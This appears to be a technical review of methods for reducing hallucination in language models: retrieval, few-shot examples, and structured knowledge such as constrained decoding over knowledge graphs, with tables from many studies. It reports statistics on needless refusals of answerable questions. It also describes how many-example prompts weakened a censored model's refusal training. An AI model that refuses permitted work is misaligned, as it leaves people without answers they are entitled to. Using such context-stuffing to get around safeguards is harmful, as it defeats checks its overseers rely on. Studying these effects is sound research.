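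*From Logs to Faults* (2026) presents checks for both that need no answer key, so they can run on a live system. They flag an answer given when the search returned nothing, and a refusal given when a relevant chunk was in the prompt. Another check lists the statements in the answer that the passages don't contain. A language model makes some of these judgements, so the earlier warnings about judge error apply.

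The system described so far searches once per question. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, survey systems in which the model runs the search itself: it writes a query, reads the results, and decides whether to search again. This lets the model recover from a poor first search and answer questions where the second query depends on the first result. It also creates a new way for fabrication to arise, since the model's intermediate conclusions stay in its working memory and an invented one can shape later searches. To trace such an error, a developer needs a log of every query and conclusion, because the final passages may look reasonable.

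### Three kinds of failure

Suppose the system gives a wrong code for the cancer that has spread to the larynx. There are three main explanations:

- **Not found.** The search returned only codes for cancers that began in the larynx.
- **Found but insufficient.** The search returned a passage about cancer spreading to the larynx, but no code.
- **Ignored or embellished.** The line for C78.31 was in the prompt, and the model still wrote C78.32, or it wrote C78.31 and added a made-up rule about when to use it.

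The quickest way to narrow down the cause of a wrong answer is to put the correct passage in the prompt by hand and ask again. If the answer is now right, the fault was probably in the search or the selection of passages. If it is still wrong, better search won't help with that question.

*RAGExplorer* (2026), a tool for comparing retrieval systems, automatically sorts failures on test questions with known evidence. For each wrong answer, it checks whether the search ranked at least 70% of the required evidence highly enough for consideration, then whether the evidence reached the prompt. It attributes the remaining errors to the model. The threshold is 70% because systems can often answer correctly from partial evidence. However, the tool labels an error "not extracted" only if all of the evidence was in the prompt.

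### When the passages are relevant but insufficient

Search engines rank passages by relevance, but a relevant passage may not contain the answer. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, illustrate this with a question about the laboratory whose room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that mentions Room 404 at CERN contains the answer, while one that only explains what a 404 error means is highly relevant but doesn't name the laboratory.

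Their article summarises *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which says a question has sufficient context if and only if some plausible answer follows from the information supplied. The answer doesn't have to be true, so last year's code book can be sufficient and still lead to the wrong code. This definition lets a program test for sufficiency without an answer key. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases, compared with 81% for checking whether the expected answer appeared in the text.

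Sufficiency matters because a model may fabricate much more often without it. Let r be the share of questions for which the search finds sufficient evidence, a the fabrication rate on those questions, and b the rate on the rest. The fabrication rate over all questions is

r · a + (1 − r) · b

Suppose the search finds evidence for 80% of questions, and a model fabricates on 5% of those and 50% of the rest. Its overall fabrication rate is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 14%. With the same retriever, a second model that fabricates on only 10% of the questions without evidence has an overall rate of 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 6%. To bring the first model down to 6% by improving the search alone, a developer would have to find evidence for about 98% of questions. Teaching the model to decline when the search finds no evidence may be much easier.

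Joren and colleagues measured rates corresponding to a and b on the 115 human-labelled cases, 54.8% of which had sufficient context. They count every wrong answer as a hallucination, so their figures include ordinary mistakes. The last column below shows their rates combined using the formula.

| Model | Wrong, sufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context | Declined, insufficient context | Wrong overall |
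| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% | 13.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% | 26.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% | 29.6% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash have the same overall error rate for different reasons. Claude was rarely wrong when it had the evidence, so better search would help it most. Flash was wrong about equally often with or without the evidence. If better search raised the share of sufficient context to 80% and the other rates stayed the same, Gemini 1.5 Pro's overall error rate would fall from 26.1% to 19.5%, while GPT-4o's would fall only from 13.9% to 13.2%. The models date from 2024 and the sample is small, so the ranking is of little use today. Splitting errors by whether the model had the evidence is still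 useful, and the canary results of do Rosario and colleagues show that products in 2026 still differed widely in how they handled missing evidence.

Adding passages can also make a model less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is expected, because retrieval gave the models evidence for many of the questions. But Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and to 66.1% with insufficient context. The second figure covers only questions whose passages were insufficient, and these may be harder, so the passages may not explain the whole rise. Joren and colleagues suspect that any supplied text makes a model more confident.

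Declining to answer whenever the passages fail the sufficiency check would discard many correct answers. On public question sets, leading models were right on 35–62% of questions with insufficient context, sometimes from memory and sometimes because the text filled in a missing step. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its confidence to predict which answers were wrong, and declined when the predicted risk was above a threshold. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2–10%.

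They also tried to train a small model, Mistral 7B, to decline to answer, by fine-tuning it on examples in which a fifth of the answers were "I don't know". On Musique, a set of questions that each require several facts, its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to about 75%, and it declined less often than before.

### When the model ignores or embellishes

Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, argue that models fail to use good evidence far more often than searches fail to find it. They split 1,500 medical questions and 3,000 questions from HotpotQA, a Wikipedia-based set, into about 35,000 smaller questions called facets. For each facet, the search returned five chunks. Three models answered in three ways: from the chunks alone (strict), from the chunks and memory together (soft), and from memory alone.

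Elchafei and colleagues based each label on which answers succeeded. They labelled the evidence missing if the search found nothing relevant and the strict answer was a refusal. They labelled it "overridden", meaning that the model's answer did not use it, if there was relevant text and the strict answer failed but one of the other two succeeded. The table gives each label's share of all facets.

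| Model | Missing, medical | Ignored, medical | Missing, HotpotQA | Ignored, HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.6% | 12.5% | 14.7% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.2% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.1% | 38.2% | 2.0% | 47.1% |
| Overall, as reported | 7.0% | 28.4% | 5.8% | 42.3% |

Overall, ignored evidence was four times as common as missing evidence on the medical questions and seven times as common on HotpotQA. Retrieval also helped in a further 38% of facets in each set, where the model failed from memory but succeeded with the retrieved chunks.

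The "ignored" figures are probably too high. All three models used the same facets and retriever, so the share of missing evidence should be about the same for each, but it ranges from 0.1% to 20.6% on the medical questions. This suggests that the label depends heavily on how a model responds. The definition also doesn't distinguish ignored evidence from insufficient evidence. If the chunks are on topic but lack the answer, a careful model will decline in strict mode and may then answer correctly from memory, in which case the facet counts as ignored.

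This happens in the paper's worked example, about an Oklahoma football player who won the Heisman Trophy. The strict answers were refusals, the others correctly named Billy Vessels, and the evidence was insufficient according to the explanation for one of the two facets. Both facets are labeled "overridden". These percentages are not fabrication rates, since the label requires a correct answer in at least one mode.

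On complex medical questions, Gemini's F1 score was 0.176 in strict mode, 0.357 in soft mode and 0.340 from memory alone. A prompt that tells a model to use only the passages can therefore lead to many fewer correct answers. But a refusal and a fabrication both score zero on F1, so these scores can't show whether the strict instruction also prevented fabrication.

*Potential for Enhanced Learning in Machine Learning Classes* (Wright, 2027) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5 answered 59 questions about a university course, with five chunks of course material supplied for each question. In 11 answers, a judge model found at least one claim that the chunks didn't support. The search missed the right page in only two of these cases. In the other nine, the model had relevant material but embellished it with details of its own.

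When the same model was given a fixed set of linked summary pages on the course topics, it stayed within its sources in 98% of answers, compared with 81% for the chunks. Wright suspects that a model given isolated excerpts tends to fill in the missing context. A simpler explanation is that the summary pages covered more, so more of what the model wrote had support. Some of the nine cases may also involve insufficient passages, because a chunk from the right page doesn't always contain the relevant detail. An unsupported claim can also be true. Because the study had 11 cases and one judge, it is better evidence that a recent model still embellishes than of how often it does.

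### Retrieval and invented skill names

Retrieval is especially effective when the answer is a name and the collection lists all the real ones. In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models to recommend skills, which are small packages of instructions that teach an AI agent to do a task. Public registries list more than a million skills. The team counted a name as invented if it appeared neither in the registries nor on GitHub, then calculated invented names as a share of the distinct names the model recommended.

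Claude Sonnet 4.6 still invented 49.4% of the distinct skill names it recommended, even though it had a web search tool and instructions to check names first. Searching for an invented name such as "file-system-operations" returns many pages because the phrase describes something real, but none of them shows that a skill with that name exists. The context is again insufficient, this time because the model searched the wrong collection.

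The team then built an index of real skill names and descriptions. For each of 2,000 prompts, the program found the ten closest skills and added their names to the prompt, with an instruction to recommend only from that list. The last two columns below show how often each model named the right skill when one was known to exist.

| Model | Invented, before | Invented, with retrieval | No output, before | No output, with retrieval | Right skill, before | Right skill, with retrieval |
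| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral-3 8B | 61.3% | 1.6% | 81.9% | 74.2% | 1.7% | 12.9% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 46.4% | 10.0% | 70.2% | 63.0% | 2.2% | 15.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 32.5% | 0.9% | 77.0% | 76.2% | 16.5% | 10.0% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 30B | 22.8% | 0.6% | 66.5% | 58.4% | 20.7% | 16.0% |
| Mean | 40.8% | 3.2% | 73.9% | 68.0% | 10.3% | 13.6% |

On average, the share of invented names fell from 40.8% to 3.2%. The instruction to stay within the list probably accounts for some of the drop, so this tests retrieval combined with a mild constraint. Every name on the list was real, so each remaining invention came from a model going outside it, which Granite did far more than the others.

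Retrieval reduced the share of prompts that produced no recommendation from 73.9% to 68.0%, and all four models answered slightly more often with it. These figures don't support Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that the models became safer mainly by answering less. Giving no recommendation may also have been correct for some prompts, because the full set includes forum questions for which no suitable skill exists. Their conclusion fits another remedy they tried much better, which was to ask the models to review their own answers and remove any name they couldn't verify. With that remedy, the share of invented names fell only to 33.2%, and the share of prompts with no output rose to 87.4%.

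The more serious weakness is that no model named the right skill more than 16.0% of the time with retrieval. Ministral and Granite improved, but Qwen and Nemotron did worse than they had without it. The right skill may often have been missing from the ten names, in which case the instruction prevented the stronger models from recalling it. Or the right name may have been on the list, and the models chose another or declined to give one. A longer list might help only in the first case, so the next step would be to check how often the ten names included the right one.

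## Choosing few-shot examples and knowing their limits

Few-shot examples are the easiest of the three methods to try. A developer can write three in an hour, without a document collection or a list of valid codes. They show a model how to answer but rarely contain the facts required for the answer.

Brown and colleagues made the method widely known with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which showed that a large model could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. Min and colleagues studied what models take from these examples in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022). According to Sinha and McDonald (2026), in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, Min and colleagues found that models mostly took the range of possible answers, the kind of input and the format, while the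 link between each input and its correct answer mattered much less. If so, examples are unlikely to fill gaps in a model's knowledge.

Those early studies measured overall accuracy, which can't show whether examples improve a model's answers or change how often it answers. Later work separates these effects. Examples also help stronger models less. *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (Ahmed, Abbas and Choudhury, 2026) tested how well small models turn network operators' requests into machine-readable settings. Three examples raised the score of Llama 3.2 3B from 0.114 to 0.440 out of 1, but Qwen3.5 9B scored 0.921 without them and 0.922 with them. Models trained to reason before answering may benefit even less.

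### A prompt with three examples

A short prompt for the larynx question could look like this:

```
Give the code for the site the cancer has spread to.
If the note names no such site, write "no code".

Note: Lung cancer. Biopsy confirms spread to the pharynx.
Code: C78.32

Note: Breast cancer with a secondary tumour in the oral cavity.
Code: C79.83

Note: Colon cancer. Scan for possible spread booked for Monday.
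Code: no code

Note: Kidney cancer, now spread to the larynx.
Code:
```

The pharynx example shows the format, a bare code with no explanation, and the level of detail, five characters instead of the vaguer C78.3. It also shows that the code should describe the new site, not the lung. The oral cavity example uses a code from another part of the classification, which should make the model less likely to keep C78.3 and change only the last digit. The colon example shows that a note can mention cancer, and even possible spread, without justifying a code. It also provides fixed wording for declining to give a code, so a program can count how often the model declines.

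The colon example doesn't quite cover the larynx question, because it shows how to decline when the *note* lacks information. In the larynx case, the note is clear, but the code is missing from the model's memory.

To write few-shot examples that answer "I don't know", a developer has to find out which questions the model can't answer. *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (2022) describes one way to do this. The researchers first tested the model on each question several times. They then built a prompt from questions it could answer, paired with their answers, and questions it usually got wrong, paired with "I don't know" or a question mark. A prompt like this has to be rebuilt for each model, since a newer one may be able to answer the questions marked as unknown.

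### What a declining example costs

Sinha and McDonald tested how including an example of declining to answer affected 13 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The task was to answer 614 questions about 104 radiology reports by copying out the relevant words. For 154 of the questions, the report contained no answer. The prompt had no examples, one answered example, two answered examples, or those two followed by an example of declining to answer.

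| Examples in the prompt | False answers, mean | Needless refusals, mean | False answers, Llama 4 Scout | Needless refusals, Llama 4 Scout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.5% | 11.7% | 26.0% | 10.0% |
| One answered | 18.3% | 10.8% | 40.3% | 5.4% |
| Two answered | 17.1% | 10.5% | 34.4% | 4.8% |
| Two answered, one declining | 14.3% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 18.5% |

False answers are measured as a share of the 154 unanswerable questions, and needless refusals as a share of the 460 answerable ones. The example of declining to answer increased needless refusals in 12 of the 13 models but reduced false answers in only seven. Across all 13 models, false answers fell by a net 55, and Llama 4 Scout accounted for 34 of that reduction.

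To find out whether the example also improved the answers themselves, Sinha and McDonald split the change in the average score into two parts. Let d_q be the change in the score for question q, n the number of questions, and E the set of answerable questions that the model answered with both prompts. Then

change = (1/n) · Σ d_q over E + (1/n) · Σ d_q over all other questions

The sum over E measures changes in answer quality, and the remaining terms measure changes in whether the model answered. Questions it refused both times contribute nothing. Adding the declining example changed the average by −0.0126, of which +0.0001 came from answer quality and −0.0127 from the decision to answer. With the example, the models declined more often but did not read more accurately.

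About three quarters of the 272 answers that the models withdrew from answerable questions had been good. On balance, the models lost about four answers, roughly three of them good, for each false answer removed. Under the penalty scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, this exchange raises the score only if t is above about 0.75, where a wrong answer loses three points.

The exchange also depends on how many questions have no answer. If that share is u and both rates change by the same amounts as here (3.7 and 2.8 percentage points), the number of answers lost for each false answer removed is

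3.7 · (1 − u) / (2.8 · u)

With a quarter of questions unanswerable, as in this test, that is about four. With one in twenty, it is about 25.

All of this comes from a single, subtle example of declining to answer. Its question was about gallbladder stones, but the report described a stone in the bile duct after the gallbladder had been removed. It was also the third and last example, so its effect can't be separated from the effects of the number of examples and its position among them.

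In the test by Ahmed and colleagues, including an example of declining a request seems to have done no harm. One of their three examples was a self-contradictory request, correctly answered with an empty list. Without step-by-step reasoning, no model rejected any of the 521 valid requests, with or without the examples. The examples alone also reduced the share of responses with an invented requirement in eight of the ten models. The faults in the 195 invalid requests, such as asking for usage both below 40% and above 80%, were probably easier to recognise than missing information in a medical report. Even so, Gemma 4 E2B rejected only 1.5% of invalid requests with the examples in its prompt.

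Combining examples with an instruction to reason step by step gave the best results. With both, Gemma 4 E4B invented a requirement in 0.8% of its responses. The combination also led some weaker models to reject up to 6.9% of valid requests.

Sinha and McDonald tested a way to reduce false answers without changing the examples. They kept a model's answer only if enough of the other 12 models had also answered. With no examples in the prompt, this cut false answers by four percentage points and raised needless refusals by one point, but it requires 13 model calls per question.

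### How many examples to use

More examples don't help much when the model lacks the knowledge it needs. Wu and colleagues, whose result for missing knowledge was described earlier, found similarly small changes on three other kinds of question. They apparently used the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions. Their hallucination rate is 100 minus the model's average score, so it includes every kind of wrong answer.

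| What the questions test | No examples | One | Three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong or outdated knowledge | 43.88% | 43.15% | 43.04% |
| Missing knowledge | 13.28% | 11.95% | 11.79% |
| Following instructions | 35.53% | 35.28% | 35.03% |
| Mathematical reasoning | 95.71% | 94.99% | 94.81% |

No rate moved by more than 1.5 points. The researchers' explanation, that extra examples mainly help with format, fits the table poorly, because the rate moved least for questions about following instructions, many of which concern format and length. Switching to the instruction-trained version of the model, with one example, helped more with wrong or outdated knowledge, lowering that rate to 38.61%. But the paper's main results give 25.53% for what appears to be the same model, so the figures are safer to compare within this table than across the paper.

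Examples help more when the prompt already contains all the information the model needs. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), models had to work out the layout of a small graph from a sequence of steps through it, then name the point two places to the right. Every model did better with examples than without, though the gains levelled off as the number of examples rose to 32. The points had different names in the examples than in the question, so the models couldn't copy an answer. In *Geometry-Aware Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), two small models improved with up to about ten examples, but their task was to detect hallucinations, which may need different help from avoiding them.

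Adding more few-shot examples to Qwen3 32B's prompts started to hurt its performance past a certain point. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, which studies Chinese models that often give false answers about censored subjects such as the Tiananmen protests. The models occasionally answer correctly, which shows that they have the facts. The team took its examples from Qwen's own answers to TruthfulQA, a public set of questions that test truthfulness. They kept the 533 answers that a judge model rated true and put a random selection into each prompt.

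A judge model scored honesty from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness. The score rose well above its starting level, peaked with 16 examples and had begun to fall at 32, although the team had expected it to keep rising. When they replaced the truthful answers with random chat unrelated to truthfulness, honesty still rose notably. They conclude that most of the gain came from filling the context with earlier conversation, which seems to weaken the model's training to refuse. Without a control like this, such as filler of equal length, the whole gain would have looked like an effect of truthful examples.

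The team tuned its methods on only ten questions, so the exact peak could be due to chance. The 16-example prompt still worked on 90 other questions and on three larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, though it didn't eliminate false answers. These results are evidence only about knowledge that a model has but withholds.

### Fixed or selected examples: the aviation study

A developer can use the same examples every time or have a program pick the ones most similar to each new question. Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, compared the two methods on 300 accident narratives from the US National Transportation Safety Board. SmolLM2, a very small model with 1.7 billion parameters, had to list safety concepts in eight categories, such as hazards and human factors, quote supporting text, and identify which concepts contributed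 to or resulted in others. Three aviation reviewers agreed on the reference answers, which contain 3,763 concepts and 467 of these relations.

The prompt contained no examples, one example, four fixed examples, or four examples that a program selected from a pool of 12 for their similarity to the narrative. The paper calls the last version "retrieval-grounded prompting", but the retrieved examples are annotated accounts of other accidents and contain no evidence about the one in the narrative. The study therefore doesn't test retrieval in the sense used in the previous section.

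The study scores concepts and relations by F1, which is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of correct, wrong and missed items. The other two measures are the share of quotations that appear word for word in the narrative and the share of outputs that meet every structural requirement. Brackets give 95% intervals where the paper reports them.

| Examples | Concepts, F1 | Relations, F1 | Quotes found in the narrative | Fully valid outputs |
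| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.7% (2.5–5.0) | 0% | No quotes | 9.7% |
| One | 30.8% (28.6–32.9) | 7.0% (4.5–9.6) | 51.8% | 53.3% |
| Four fixed | 31.5% (29.7–33.3) | 5.1% (3.3–7.0) | 54.0% (50.9–57.1) | 42.7% (37.0–48.3) |
| Four selected | 32.3% (30.4–34.1) | 4.5% (2.5–6.6) | 59.5% (56.1–62.7) | 33.3% (28.0–38.7) |

Nearly all of the gain in concepts came from the first example. Much of that gain was due to formatting, since a program could read only 71 of the 300 outputs without an example and 256 with one. But the example evidently also helped the model decide what to list, because the share of listed concepts that were correct, which excludes unreadable outputs, rose from 14.8% to 51.5%.

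Selecting examples instead of using the four fixed ones made no clear difference to concepts (a gain of 0.75 percentage points, with an interval from −0.92 to 2.40) or relations (a change of −0.65 points, from −3.39 to 2.12). Selection increased word-for-word quotation by 5.42 points (1.89 to 8.85) and reduced fully valid outputs by 9.33 points (1.33 to 17.00).

None of the four measures is a fabrication rate. If a quotation fails the check, the model may have invented it or only paraphrased slightly, and a quotation that passes may not support the concept beside it. An incorrect concept may be real but placed in the wrong category.

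The content of the examples seems to have mattered more than how they were chosen. Given the single fixed example, which contained no human factors, the model identified none of the 212 in the narratives. The four fixed examples contained four human factors and one environmental factor in total, while the selected sets averaged about two of each. With the selected sets, F1 for environmental factors rose from 0.5% to 12.6%, but F1 for human factors fell from 16.0% to 5.4%. Nanyonga and colleagues did not vary the categories separately, so other differences between the examples could be responsible. It still makes sense to check that a set of examples covers every kind of answer, including rare ones.

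They also ran Qwen3-8B on 35 of the narratives. In each cell below, SmolLM2's result on the same 35 comes first and Qwen's second.

| Examples | Concepts, F1 | Relations, F1 | Quotes found in the narrative | Fully valid outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.4% / 46.3% | 0% / 0% | No quotes / 78.9% | 5.7% / 34.3% |
| One | 35.7% / 51.4% | 5.4% / 34.6% | 56.5% / 70.4% | 60.0% / 74.3% |
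| Four fixed | 36.1% / 49.9% | 7.3% / 24.3% | 58.7% / 74.9% | 34.3% / 80.0% |
| Four selected | 36.9% / 48.6% | 1.3% / 27.2% | 62.4% / 75.5% | 42.9% / 85.7% |

With one example, Qwen scored 15.7 points higher than SmolLM2 on concepts (8.7 to 22.8) and 29.3 points higher on relations (14.9 to 43.2). Qwen depended on the example far less than SmolLM2 did for concepts, but neither model found any correct relations without one. Going from one example to four made Qwen's outputs valid more often and SmolLM2's less often, so a prompt tuned on one model may work poorly on another. The results come from the first 35 narratives processed, not a random sample, and a single output changes a validity rate by almost three points.

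Other ways of selecting examples may do better. On some detection tasks, the method in *Geometry-Aware Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* beat standard similarity search by up to 9.9 points of accuracy with Mistral-7B. But if the examples are drawn from past notes with their codes, the most similar note may well contain the code C78.31, so the test would partly measure retrieval.

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao et al., 2021) and *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu et al., 2022) found that a model's accuracy can also depend on the order of the examples and the balance of answers among them. Running the test questions with the examples in several orders will show how much order matters for a particular model. If reordering changes the fabrication rate as much as switching remedies does, a comparison based on one order is weak evidence of which remedy works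 better.

### How examples go wrong

The model may copy something from an example that doesn't belong in the new answer. For the larynx note, it might write C78.32, the code from the pharynx example, which a validator would accept. If C78.32 disappears from the answer when the pharynx example is replaced with one about another site, the model was probably copying. Ahmed and colleagues made copied values easy to spot by inventing examples that shared no value with the real data.

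Earlier answers in a long conversation can have a similar effect, though nobody chose them as examples. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, found that hallucination rates rose in later turns on tasks that required citations. It attributes the rise to the model seeing the whole conversation each time it answers. The rate fell on coding tasks, so earlier turns don't always increase hallucination.

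If every example has an answer, a model may treat every question as answerable. The clearest case is Llama 4 Scout, whose rate of false answers rose from 26.0% to 40.3% after one answered example. Claude Opus 5's rate rose from 16.2% to 20.1% with two. But DeepSeek V3.2's rate fell from 26.0% to 17.5%, so the effect has to be measured for each model. It is visible only on questions that have no answer, because on any others, declining less often looks like an improvement.

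Few-shot examples share the context window with the instructions, the question and the answer, so they can use up the space. Three examples raised the average prompt in the radiology test from 1,205 to 2,065 tokens, and examples built on long contracts would take far more. If the answer runs out of space, it stops mid-sentence, which is easy to notice. If the software cuts the prompt instead, the problem is harder to notice, because the model may lose the instruction to decline and still answer fluently. Counting the tokens before each call helps avoid this. Too few examples can also waste space. SmolLM2 ran to its output limit on 213 of 300 narratives with no examples, compared with 38 when it had one. In a system that also retrieves documents, extra examples may push out the passage that contains the answer.

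## Constraining answers with structured knowledge

Retrieved documents and worked examples change what a model is likely to write, but the model can still write anything. Structured knowledge can rule out some outputs, and how many depends on whether the software applies it before, during or after generation. Here are five forms it can take for the larynx question, from weakest to strongest.

| Form | How it works | What it guarantees |
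| --- | --- | --- |
| Ontology or schema text in the prompt | The model reads the part of the classification on secondary cancers | Nothing about the output |
| Facts from a knowledge graph | A search adds the entry that links the larynx to C78.31 | The supplied facts are in the graph |
| Constrained decoding | The software blocks tokens that can't continue a listed code | A finished code is on the list |
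| Validator with rejection or retry | A program checks the finished code | An accepted code passes the checks |
| Tool that alone may supply the value | The model writes a query, and the software copies the code from the result | The code is what the source returned for that query |

None of the five guarantees that the code fits the patient.

### Definitions in the prompt

In *Beyond Statistical Parroting*, Babaei Giglou, Burbach and colleagues (2025) pasted the whole Pizza Ontology into the prompt. This ontology is a teaching example with 100 classes and 800 formal statements about pizzas, bases and toppings. Six models answered 51 questions with and without it. The team scored each answer by its cosine similarity to a reference answer, a measure of how close the two texts are in meaning. They tried four file formats containing the same facts, and RDF/XML worked best for most of the models.

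| Model | No ontology | With ontology (RDF/XML) | With ontology (worst format) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 39.7% | 34.7% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.5% | 44.3% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.8% | 57.1% | 51.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 54.2% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 45.7% | 60.3% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.4% | 55.2% | 39.7% |

The smallest model scored lower with the ontology than without it, in every format, probably because it couldn't process so much formal notation. The medium and large models gained 9 to 15 points with RDF/XML, and going from about 8 billion parameters to about 70 billion added little. Format mattered even for a large model, as Llama 3.3 70B scored lower with the worst format than with no ontology.

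The researchers conclude that the ontology reduced hallucination, but similarity to the reference answers doesn't measure how often a model fabricates. If the right answer is a list of three pizzas, a list with two of them and an invented third would still score well. The reference answers also came from the ontology, so a model without it could lose points for a sensible answer about real pizzas.

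Definitions seem to help most on subjects the model knows least about. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 50 business tasks, using ontologies from a commercial platform that Tuan's company builds. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ontology text raised scores by about 0.28 for Vietnamese banking and insurance and by about 0.12 for three industries in English. It lowered scores for some well-known terms, including on a question about the "combined ratio", a standard measure in insurance, where the score fell from 0.81 to 0.50. Ordinary paragraphs from the same source material had an overall mean score of 0.83, against 0.77 for the ontology. The difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no reason to prefer formal structure when the model only reads the material.

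### Facts from a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (Niall Ferguson, child, Thomas Ferguson). A system can look up the triples around the names in a question and add them to the prompt. This is a type of retrieval and can fail in the same ways.

Gaps in the graph are another problem. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) describes a system that tries to fill in missing links while it answers. Most of its remaining errors came from evidence it hadn't found, and fewer from the model choosing badly among the facts it had.

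### Blocking invalid tokens

Constrained decoding works on the probabilities the model computes for the next token. The software sets the probability of every disallowed token to zero, then divides the others by their sum so that they add up to one again. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write this in a form equivalent to

P_C(t) = P(t) / Z if token t is allowed, and 0 if it is not

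where Z is the sum of P over all the allowed tokens.

Suppose the model has written C78.3 and gives the next digit a probability of 0.6 for 7, 0.3 for 2 and 0.1 for 1. C78.37 is not a listed code, so the software blocks the 7. The remaining probabilities add up to Z = 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Dividing by Z gives the 2 a probability of 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 and the 1 a probability of 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25.

Invented codes fall from 60% of answers to none, and the right code, C78.31, rises from 10% to 25%. C78.32, the real code for the wrong site, also rises, from 30% to 75%. The hospital gets fewer wrong codes overall (75% instead of 90%), but checking them against the list would no longer catch any.

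For an answer of T tokens, the effect multiplies:

P_C(answer) = P(answer) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

Z is never greater than one, so blocking tokens cannot make a permitted answer less likely. Nguyen and colleagues use this to prove that constrained decoding doesn't lower accuracy, given the same prompt and the same preceding reasoning, as long as the rule permits the right answer. If the rule excludes the right answer, that answer's probability becomes zero, however high it was before. A tighter rule helps more because it removes more wrong options, which makes Z smaller.

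One test of constrained answers used a puzzle in which the model joins the last letters of four names. The model reasoned freely, and a second model then extracted the answer. Requiring the extracted answer to have exactly four letters raised accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1% for Qwen3 1.7B and from 86.8% to 89.9% for Qwen3.5 9B. Part of the gain comes from tidier formatting, because the scoring counts a right answer as wrong if a program can't extract it.

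### Walking only real paths in a graph

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, apply constrained decoding to chains of facts. Their system works in five steps:

1. It finds the names in the question and lists every path of up to two links from them in the knowledge graph.
2. It writes the paths as text and stores them in a prefix tree, which shows, for any beginning of a path, which tokens can come next.
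3. A small model, fine-tuned for the task, generates ten paths. The software blocks every token that would leave the tree.
4. After each path, the blocking stops and the small model writes a candidate answer.
5. A general model, such as GPT-4o mini, reads the paths and candidates and gives the final answer.

In one example, the question is who Niall Ferguson's wife is. Without the constraint, the model produced a false path from Ferguson to a daughter, Mabel Rose Ferguson, and from her to a parent, Alyssa Mastromonaco, which led to a false answer. With the constraint, the path ran from Ferguson to his son Thomas and then to Thomas's parent Ayaan Hirsi Ali, the correct answer.

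Luo and colleagues claim "zero reasoning hallucination" for the method, meaning that every generated path exists in the graph. They measured this only on questions the system answered correctly. The result was 100% on two sets of questions, which is guaranteed if the blocking works. The comparison without the constraint is more informative. Without it, the system answered about as many questions correctly on the harder set, but only 48.1% of those correct answers came with a path that existed in the graph. The constraint is therefore very useful to anyone who wants to check the reasoning behind an answer.

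The claim doesn't cover the answers. On the harder set, the best version gave at least one right answer to 75.8% of questions and had an F1 score of 61.7%. The software doesn't constrain the candidate answers or the final answer, so a model could still write a name that its path doesn't lead to.

A path can exist in the graph and still lead to a wrong answer. When the team used Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning to generate the paths, every path was real, but the system found a right answer for only 28% of the easier questions, compared with about 93% after fine-tuning. ChatGPT without the graph scored 59.3%. *StressEval* (2026), a method for generating harder test questions, uses the term "path confusion" for taking a short, prominent path that doesn't match the meaning of the question. The path in the Ferguson example gave the right answer, but having a child with someone is not the same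 as being married to them. For a man with children from an earlier marriage, the same kind of path could lead to a former wife.

The method also inherits the graph's errors. Luo and colleagues assume that facts in knowledge graphs are usually verified. If a fact in the graph is wrong or out of date, the constraint can force the model to repeat it, even when the model's own memory is correct.

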